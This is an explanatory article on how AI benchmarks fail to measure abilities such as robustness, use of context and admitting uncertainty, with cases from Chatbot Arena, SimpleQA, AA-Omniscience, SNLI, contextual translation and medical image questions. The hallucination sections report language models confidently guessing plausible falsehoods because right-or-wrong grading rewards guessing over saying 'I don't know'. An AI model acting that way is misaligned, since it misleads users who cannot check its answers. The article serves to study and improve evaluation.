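# Abilities that AI benchmarks leave unmeasured, and how auxiliary validation sets reveal them

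## What it means for a benchmark to reward an ability

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring answers to them. The items might be photographs that a program must label or school mathematics problems that it must solve, and the simplest rule counts the correct answers. A model here is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, either an image classifier, which labels pictures, or a language model, which answers or continues a text. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. In their survey of problems with language benchmarks, *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note that researchers take the score to represent a model's ability at the task. This inference holds only as far as the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability people say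 it measures.

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three sets. The learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the training data, researchers compare candidate models on the validation data, and they keep the test data for a final measurement. These sets are like the book exercises, mock papers and official test that someone taking a driving theory test works through. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, follows this division. It picks the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that succeeds most often on validation tasks. Only then does it run the benchmark, Terminal-Bench, and it uses those scores only for reporting.

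The official theory test follows the same syllabus as the book, so it is in-distribution, meaning that the test data comes from the same source as the training data. A theory test from a country with different signs and priority rules would be out-of-distribution, because it comes from a different source. Suppose the learner has noticed that the longest of the four options is usually right. This trick works as long as the same people write the questions, but it may not work abroad. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer on the benchmark but not in general, is called a shortcut.

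### Four choices that people make by score

A benchmark score affects models only through the choices people make based on it. Those choices favour some properties of models over others, a tendency called selection pressure. This pressure is likely to be strong in AI, where large experiments and benchmark results often drive progress more than explanatory theory does, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

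The smallest of these choices is which checkpoint to keep. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two models for a programming assistant whose developers followed each training run with a quick test of 19 items. Scores rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints, with a low of 14, and both models that shipped had the highest score in their run. *Paritok-4B* (2026), by contrast, describes a model that shortens text for programs that write code. Its developers released the checkpoint from step 2,000, although their published measurements favour the one from step 2,200. Only the earlier checkpoint had passed all four of their tests on real workloads. An auxiliary validation set is a second, targeted set of items that people use alongside a benchmark to measure an ability the benchmark does not isolate, and those four tests served this purpose on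 a small scale.

Laboratories also choose training data and methods by score, usually on small models first, because large ones cost too much to train twice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes this as the ordinary way to choose an architecture, a training method and a body of text. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, trained 33 small models on each candidate mixture of data, used them to predict a large model's benchmark scores, and compared the mixtures by those predictions. An ability that none of the benchmarks tests can affect such a comparison only indirectly. To guard against this, the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), another open family, made their decisions with one suite of benchmarks and did not run the finished model on four others until after its release.

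A company then decides which variant of a model to release, and users decide which model to adopt. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that leaderboards guide adoption, and that a ranking of noisy scores rewards luck along with ability. When two models have similar scores, the ranking can reward mostly luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that in 391 the higher model's lead had no statistical support. Choosing a model because it ranks one place higher therefore hardly favours any particular property, since selection can do so only when the gaps between scores are larger than the noise.

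### The Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can't easily observe how a developer chooses which variant to release, because the losing variants stay private. The best-documented case concerns Llama 4, a family of language models that Meta released in April 2025, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site has no fixed items, so it is a benchmark only in a looser sense, but it still ranks models by converting the votes into ratings. The rating scale is like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

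In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled LMArena contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased model variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They found ten from Google over the same months and none from academic laboratories. Providers could withdraw a variant after seeing its rating. LMArena does not dispute the practice, and describes the codenamed tests as a way for companies to learn what to release publicly.

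The two sides dispute how much a company gains by picking the best-rated of several variants. If N equally good variants each receive a rating with a random error of standard deviation σ, the best rating will on average exceed the true value by σ times a factor that grows slowly with N (about 1.5 for ten variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50), so the gain depends heavily on σ. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the spread in that simulation was arbitrary, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026)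 estimates a gain of 32 to 56 points for 27 variants on a sample of 4,676 contests, depending on the evaluation set-up. Variants of one model also resemble one another, which reduces the gain from chance. Under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live LMArena site. They entered one model twice under different names and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is the size one would expect from chance. But a company that is allowed to keep the higher rating still benefits from that chance difference.

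Luck of this kind inflates a model's rating without improving the model. Real differences between variants matter more to which abilities a score favours. LMArena's serious defence here is that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is right if the model voters like best is also the best in ways they cannot see in a short exchange.

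Llama 4 casts doubt on that assumption. Meta's launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a rating of 1417 on LMArena. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that this version ranked second on the site, and fifth once the site corrected for length and formatting. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the version's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The ordinary, downloadable Maverick later ranked 32nd, though many of the gaps between ranks were small, so the fall looks steeper than it was. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preference. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) reports Meta's reply that it experiments with all kinds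 of versions; LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid this. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* (The Decoder) quotes Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and reports him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama.

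Nobody outside Meta has published the private ratings, but it is reasonable to infer that the experimental version scored highest of the 27. Selection by votes determined which model appeared on the leaderboard, but the public received a different one, so anyone who adopted Llama 4 for its rank did not get the ranked model. Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that lists a model before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. The policy also treats the ratings of models that were tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants in private.

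### Rewarded, ignored and penalised abilities

A benchmark rewards an ability if, of two otherwise identical models, the one with more of that ability scores higher. It ignores the ability if the two score the same, and penalises it if the model with more of it scores lower. For example, a driving theory test rewards knowing the road signs and ignores skill at parallel parking. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, the test also penalises candidates who leave a question blank because they don't know the answer, since a guess might have earned a mark. One benchmark may reward an ability that another ignores, as a practical driving test does with parking.

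Chatbot Arena presumably does little to reward comprehension of very long texts, because visitors comparing two answers will seldom paste in a novel. In a test of this ability reported by The Decoder, Maverick correctly answered 28.1% of questions on stories of 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader with long documents to process could therefore learn little from a launch announcement with a high rating. The results do not show that chasing votes damaged the ability, since the tests seem to have used the public model rather than the experimental one, and Meta attributed the uneven early results to faulty installations.

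An ability that a benchmark ignores may still rise along with scores, because the two share causes. A larger model with more and better training data tends to improve at many things, including things no one tested. How far the ability rises depends on its correlation with the score among the candidates. If the relation is roughly linear with a correlation of 0.5, a model two standard deviations above the average in score will be, on average, one standard deviation above it in the ability. If the correlation is zero, the model will be, on average, no better than the rest in the ability. Even a penalised ability can rise if the shared causes outweigh the penalty.

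The correlation between a benchmark score and an ability depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark. When models differ greatly in size, the larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Among variants of a single model, size no longer explains the differences in scores, which may instead come from style or the choice of tuning data. For example, Singh and colleagues tuned models under a fixed budget and raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in the mixture from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings on the live site. The objection is fair, but performance on ArenaHard still improved more than performance on the other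 tasks.

*Olmo 3* includes results in which a lead on one set of mathematics benchmarks holds on another test, and results in which it reverses. Among the models with seven to nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Qwen3 8B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks that guided Olmo's development, 67.2. It also had the highest score, 47.7, on DeepMind Math, one of four benchmarks that the developers had held back. Olmo 3 7B scored 54.7 on the development benchmarks and 23.7 on DeepMind Math, while Gaperon 8B scored 16.9 and 34.1. Since a lead can reverse between two tests of the same subject, one should be slow to assume that it carries over to robustness or to honesty about uncertainty. Models with equal scores can also differ in other ways, which is called underspecification.

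### Robustness and context sensitivity

Robustness means keeping the right answer when something irrelevant to it changes. Context sensitivity means changing the answer when, and only when, the context changes the right answer. People often use "robust" for both, which causes trouble. Three versions of this question show why: "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?"

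| Version | Right answer | Model that ignores added sentences | Model that adds every number it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| With "The ticket costs 20 pounds." | 15:00 | 15:00 | 15:20 |
| With "The train also waits 20 minutes at a signal." | 15:20 | 15:00 | 15:20 |

The model that ignores added sentences passes the second version and fails the third, while the model that adds every number does the reverse. A test with only the first two versions would give full marks to a model that ignores context, so anyone who used it to choose models would be selecting for inattention while believing they were selecting for robustness. Consistency is easier to achieve than either robustness or attention to context, because it only requires giving the same answer, right or wrong, to versions that mean the same. For example, a model that replies 14:50 to both of the first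 two versions is consistent.

For any benchmark, one can ask whether choosing models by score also favours abilities that the benchmark does not test, especially robustness, the right use of context and the admission of uncertainty. The easiest check is to read the scoring rule and see whether the ability can earn points at all. The next is to remove the context from the items and see whether scores fall, and the third is to compare many models and see whether those with higher scores are also stronger in the ability. If doubt remains, one can build an auxiliary validation set, show that it measures the missing ability, and use it alongside the benchmark when choosing a model.

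## Reading the scoring rule: can the ability earn points?

The first check uses the scoring rule alone to calculate the expected scores of two models that differ only in the ability. Sometimes the result is obvious. Suppose a benchmark asks only one version of each question, and one model would get the answer wrong if the question also mentioned an irrelevant detail, such as the price of a ticket. That model gets the same score as one that would still answer correctly.

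### An ability that decides few items

More often, an ability matters on only a small share of a benchmark's questions. Suppose that 4% of the questions contain a detail that changes the answer, like the train's 20-minute wait at a signal. Model A tends to miss such details, and gets 93% of the ordinary questions right but only 40% of those with such a detail. Model B misses fewer of them and gets 90% of both kinds right.

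- Model A: 0.96 × 93 + 0.04 × 40 = 90.9
- Model B: 0.96 × 90 + 0.04 × 90 = 90.0

Model A scores higher, although it fails most of the questions that test careful reading. Let d be the share of deciding items. Model A scores 93(1 − d) + 40d, or 93 − 53d, and model B always scores 90, so B leads only when d exceeds 3/53, or about 5.7%. In general, the threshold is A's lead on the ordinary items divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit on the deciding items, here 3/(3 + 50).

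This benchmark rewards careful reading, since A's score would rise by 2 points if it read as carefully as B and did no worse elsewhere. But its developers could gain the same 2 points by raising its accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to about 95%, and they will presumably do whichever is easier. Selecting models by score therefore has almost the same effect on careful reading as if the benchmark didn't measure it.

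The item-level results would show the difference at once to someone who knew which 40 questions to look at. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, A's overall lead is about nine questions, no more than the chance error in either score. On the 40 deciding questions, A gets 16 right and B gets 36, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

### Uneven performance behind an average

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for this kind of unevenness without labelling the items by hand. Their method puts two questions in the same group if a given model distributes its probability over the possible answers in a similar way for both. It then measures the model's accuracy in each group and condenses the results into a number between 0 and 1, which they call HARMONY. Each group i receives a weight

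p_i ∝ w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²),

where w_i is the group's share of the items, a_i the model's accuracy in it, μ the overall accuracy and b a measure of how much the groups typically differ. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of groups. It is high when the groups are similar in size and the model does about equally well in all of them.

In the example above, if the ordinary and the deciding questions are the two groups, model A has a HARMONY of 0.07 and model B has one of 0.24. B's value is low even though its accuracy is the same in both groups, because one group holds 96% of the items. A low value can therefore come from uneven group sizes as well as from uneven accuracy, and only the accuracy for each group can show which.

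Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families, and it varied substantially between benchmarks. They then removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark's questions, choosing ones that were very similar to others and removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, often by more than chance would explain. A PubMedQA score therefore depends partly on how many near-duplicates the benchmark contains.

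Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. Across successive checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily while accuracy changed only slightly. Checkpoints with nearly equal scores therefore had different strengths, which is an example of underspecification within a single benchmark.

The study is good evidence that averages hide uneven performance, but HARMONY is not a test for missing abilities. It groups questions by the model's behaviour, so it could miss an ability that matters for a few questions in every group. It also cannot detect an ability that no question requires, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that high HARMONY does not rule out narrow coverage.

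### Abstention under right-or-wrong grading

Dilution weakens the reward for an ability, but a scoring rule can also turn the reward into a penalty. The clearest case is abstention, or declining to answer when one doesn't know. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other says "I don't know" to all 40. Right-or-wrong grading gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so the guesser wins 64 to 60 despite giving 36 wrong answers. If each question had four options, blind guessing would get about 10 of the 40 right, and the guesser would win by about 70 to 60.

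The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so anyone who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure should deduct 3 points per error. Rescoring the example gives:

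| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −44 | 60 |

The models tie at t = 0.1 because one guess in ten was right. With any larger penalty, the abstaining model scores higher. The same calculation applies when a laboratory uses the score as the training reward. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model gets no reward for learning when to abstain.

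When a scoring rule penalizes wrong answers, a model needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that abstains at random misses points on questions it could have answered, and one that always abstains gets zero.

### How leading evaluations treat "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this arithmetic helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They point out that a model that always signals its uncertainty will score lower on most benchmarks than a similar model that guesses instead. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, adds a short proof. If abstaining always earns zero and at least one answer has some chance of being right, however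 small, then abstaining is never the best choice.

Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in tracing the fault to the way people grade models. The proof doesn't depend on their affiliation, and anyone can check the accompanying survey by reading the scoring rules. The survey covers ten influential evaluations: SWE-bench, a set of software problems; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions; and the existing tests collected by two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the ten, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a plausible invention may still score higher than an honest refusal.

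Ten evaluations chosen for their influence cannot represent all benchmarks. The wider HELM collection, for example, includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is often "can't tell". Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that got every answer wrong while stating 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

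Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows the effect of the penalty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% right answers and 20.8% wrong ones, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones. o4-mini leads by 4.6 points on accuracy, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, it scores −56.2 to GPT-5-mini's −4.8. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead did not come from knowing more. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy because it declined questions that it could sometimes have guessed correctly.

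### Stating the penalty in the question

How heavily a benchmark should penalise errors depends on how the model will be used. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift could do a great deal. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include in each question the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when the rules favour guessing and abstain when errors are heavily penalised. Evaluators can measure whether it adjusts by testing it at several penalties.

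They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four of the leading models at the time. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
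|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Accuracy fell for all four models when they used the safeguard, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty for errors, every model scored higher with the safeguard, whether or not the question stated the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to reverse the developer's incentive. An open rubric also gives the model the scoring rule.

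Kalai and colleagues also report small gains, of 1 or 2 points, under open rubrics with no penalty. This result is less telling, because abstaining is pointless without a penalty. In that setting they replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so the gains reflect a second attempt rather than better abstention.

Open rubrics make a test less realistic, as their proposers acknowledge, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could follow stated penalties well and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request.

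### Whether incentives are the root cause

Scoring rules are arguably not the root cause of hallucination, since models invent facts before anyone grades them. The theoretical half of the same work supports this objection. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that is well calibrated after this stage will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many other facts the text leaves out.

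On this account, grading explains why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training, which are supposed to remove them. A stronger form of the objection would deny that too, because a model may be unable to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, in which case no incentive could train it when to abstain.

The table above allows a partial test. Stating the penalty was enough to raise GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Random abstention would have lowered these positive scores towards zero, so the models must have withheld answers that were more likely than average to be wrong. This means they had some ability to identify their likely errors, but did not use it until the instructions stated the penalty.

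But telling the models the rule did not solve the problem. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything. Poor self-assessment therefore remains a second cause. Its origin is unclear, because these models came out of years of development in which most tests rewarded guessing, and changing the instructions cannot undo that. Separating the two causes would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

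The objection limits how much we can expect a new scoring rule to reduce hallucination, but it doesn't affect the check. Whatever makes a model hallucinate, a right-or-wrong score gives it no more points for answering "I don't know" than for answering incorrectly.

### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. It consists of factual questions on subjects from law to software engineering, and the testing company Artificial Analysis runs it on new models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The company also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. If C is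 the accuracy in per cent and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, the net score is C − (100 − C)h.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The best net score was 4.8, so even the leader was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. By early September 2026 the top score was 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The test may have encouraged this improvement, but models also improved at much else over those months, so the rise alone is weak evidence that it did.

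The company replaced the question set in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The page gives only some of the accuracies and hallucination rates in its text, so the others in the table are calculated from the formula and marked "about". The table's last column shows what the same answers would score with a penalty of 3.

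| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and a leaderboard that ranked by accuracy would put it well ahead of Carbon. But it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Someone who can check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who can't, and more so the more harm an error would do. Claude Opus 5.5 probably falls between them. It reached 66% accuracy at a slightly lower effort setting, and if its accuracy was the same at the highest setting, its hallucination rate there was about 53%.

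A model needs more than a low hallucination rate to score well. On the older question set, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know, and it may have known very little. On the newer set, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its absence from the top three net scores implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

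Two comparisons on the older set show that higher accuracy can come with more guessing, but doesn't have to. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two models' net scores were level. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

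Many people look only at a combined ranking, so how a rule like this counts toward the total also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index, version 5.0.1, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%. Under these weights, the guesser from the earlier example earns 6.4 index points (64% of 10, and nothing for avoiding hallucination), while the abstaining model earns 11.0. If accuracy counted for the full 15%, the guesser would lead by 9.6 to 9.0. The index therefore rewards abstention on these questions, but it also includes a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam that still uses right-or-wrong grading.

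Even under this rule, a model with many errors can gain nothing on this part of the index by learning the answers to questions it used to decline. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly and 220 wrongly, and declines 100, which is roughly Fable 5.1's pattern. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, its net score rises from 46 to 47, but its contribution to the index falls slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35. This happens because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Those responses fall from 320 to 310, so the same 220 errors produce a higher rate.

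## Removing the context: does the benchmark require models to use it?

Many benchmark questions come with material that the answer should depend on, such as a photograph, a passage or an earlier conversation. The second check is to delete that material and run the benchmark again. In a driving theory test, for example, you could cover the photograph of a junction in a question about who goes first. If learners still choose the right option, the question doesn't require them to interpret the photograph.

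The score without the material needs to be compared with a chance baseline, the score a model would get with no useful information. With k options, the baseline is 1/k, or, if some answers are more common than others, the score from always giving the most common one. Suppose learners get 70% with the photographs covered, and each question has four options. If they can answer a share q of the questions from other cues and guess on the rest, their score is q + (1 − q)/4, so q is 60%. Reading junctions well can then make a difference on only 40% of the questions.

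If a model keeps its score after the context is removed, a shortcut or prior knowledge is enough to earn that score. Models given the context, such as a photograph, may still use it. Testing whether they do requires questions on which the shortcut and the context lead to different answers.

### Hypotheses that give away their labels

This check became well known through natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always picking the most common label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, a widely used dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word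 pairs in the hypotheses. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text and has a baseline of 35%.

The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same methods. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" predicted the contradiction label. For entailment, they used a more general word, such as "animal" in place of "dog". For neutral, they added a purpose or a reason, which made those hypotheses longer.

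Gururangan and colleagues then called an item easy if their classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. They ran three of the best models of the time on both groups, this time with the premise.

| Model | All SNLI items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

They conclude that the models relied heavily on the clues. The gap of more than 20 points supports this, although the hard items may be harder for other reasons too. But the models scored about twice the chance rate on the hard items, so they must have made some use of the premise. The three models also rank the same in every column, so the one with the highest SNLI score also did best where the clues failed. Even a benchmark with a serious shortcut can therefore favour the ability it is supposed to measure.

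Removing the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Other datasets have similar flaws. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets, and that on six of them the models did better than always guessing the most common label. Language models don't write cleaner items either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test items and 88% on items that GPT-4 had written.

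When a model scores about the same with and without the context, it also matters whether both scores are low. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark of items that people wrote to fool existing models. On its second round, a model trained only on this benchmark scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. The hypotheses alone provided few clues to the answers, but the items were so hard that the premise hardly helped.

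### Translation errors that appear only between sentences

Scoring translations one sentence at a time can hide whether a model used the context. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied a program that translated English film subtitles into Russian sentence by sentence. Annotators judged the translations of 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. In 11% of the pairs, at least one translation was bad on its own. In another 7%, both were acceptable alone but clashed when read together, for example because a speaker switched between the formal and informal Russian "you" while addressing the same person. Checking each sentence separately would therefore have missed about 40% of the faulty pairs.

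BLEU, the standard score, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and this kind of inconsistency barely affects it. If a name has two accepted Russian forms, a program that always uses the same one may match the human translation every time or not at all, so consistency does little to raise its average score.

Voita and colleagues therefore built contrastive test sets. Each item contains a correct translation of a short passage and incorrect ones whose sentences are plausible individually but don't fit the context. A program passes an item if it assigns the correct translation the highest probability. The politeness items are symmetrical, so a program without access to the context scores exactly 50%. The table compares three programs on BLEU and three of the contrastive sets.

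| Program | BLEU | Politeness | Consistent names | Omitted verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates each sentence alone | 32.40 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 28.4% |
| Revises that translation using the context | 32.38 | 81.6% | 58.1% | 80.0% |
| Translates several sentences joined together | 31.56 | 83.5% | 47.5% | 76.6% |

BLEU can't distinguish the first two programs, a clear example of underspecification. It ranks the third last, even though the third is far better than the first at politeness and omitted verbs. BLEU is also a misleading guide to when to stop training. The second program's score levelled off after 40,000 training batches, while its consistency in names was still improving.

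The problem persists with large language models. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey, reports that automatic scores hardly change when models receive random context, and that contrastive sets detect more of the harm. Mohammed and Niculae scrambled the context for nine language models and two older systems. According to the summary of their results in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), gains in the overall quality of document translation did not carry over to pronouns. A weakness of contrastive sets is that they test which translation a model ranks higher, not what it would write. *DOLFIN* (2025) also notes that they exist only for some languages and for well-studied kinds of error.

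### Medical questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) applied the check to health AI. They took multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a scan, photograph or other image from the medical journals New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, and tested six models with and without the images. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy with the image, then without it. The table covers five of the models and omits DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly throughout.

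| Model | NEJM | JAMA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9%, 67.6% | 86.6%, 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9%, 67.0% | 84.8%, 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 65.0% | 84.8%, 74.9% |
| o4-mini | 75.9%, 66.5% | 80.5%, 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9%, 37.3% | 69.9%, 68.9% |

Without the images, GPT-5 kept 84% of its NEJM score and 96% of its JAMA score. On JAMA, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were level with images but almost 8 points apart without them, a difference that a leaderboard would not show. Gemini may make more use of the images, or it may get less from the text.

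These results alone don't prove that the models used a dubious shortcut, because a doctor might also reach the diagnosis from a good case description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%, but without the images GPT-5 and o3 scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. By the formula above, GPT-5 answered about 22% of the questions using cues other than the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the whole question is "What is the diagnosis?" and the image is missing, but the grading counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-4o ranked last.

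The researchers also replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, first one and eventually all four. With all four replaced and no image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance rate, so the cue must have depended on the original set of options. The models may have seen these published questions in training and recognised them by their options, or the options may give away the answer by themselves, as the SNLI hypotheses did. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because unrelated options are easy to rule out when the model can see the picture.

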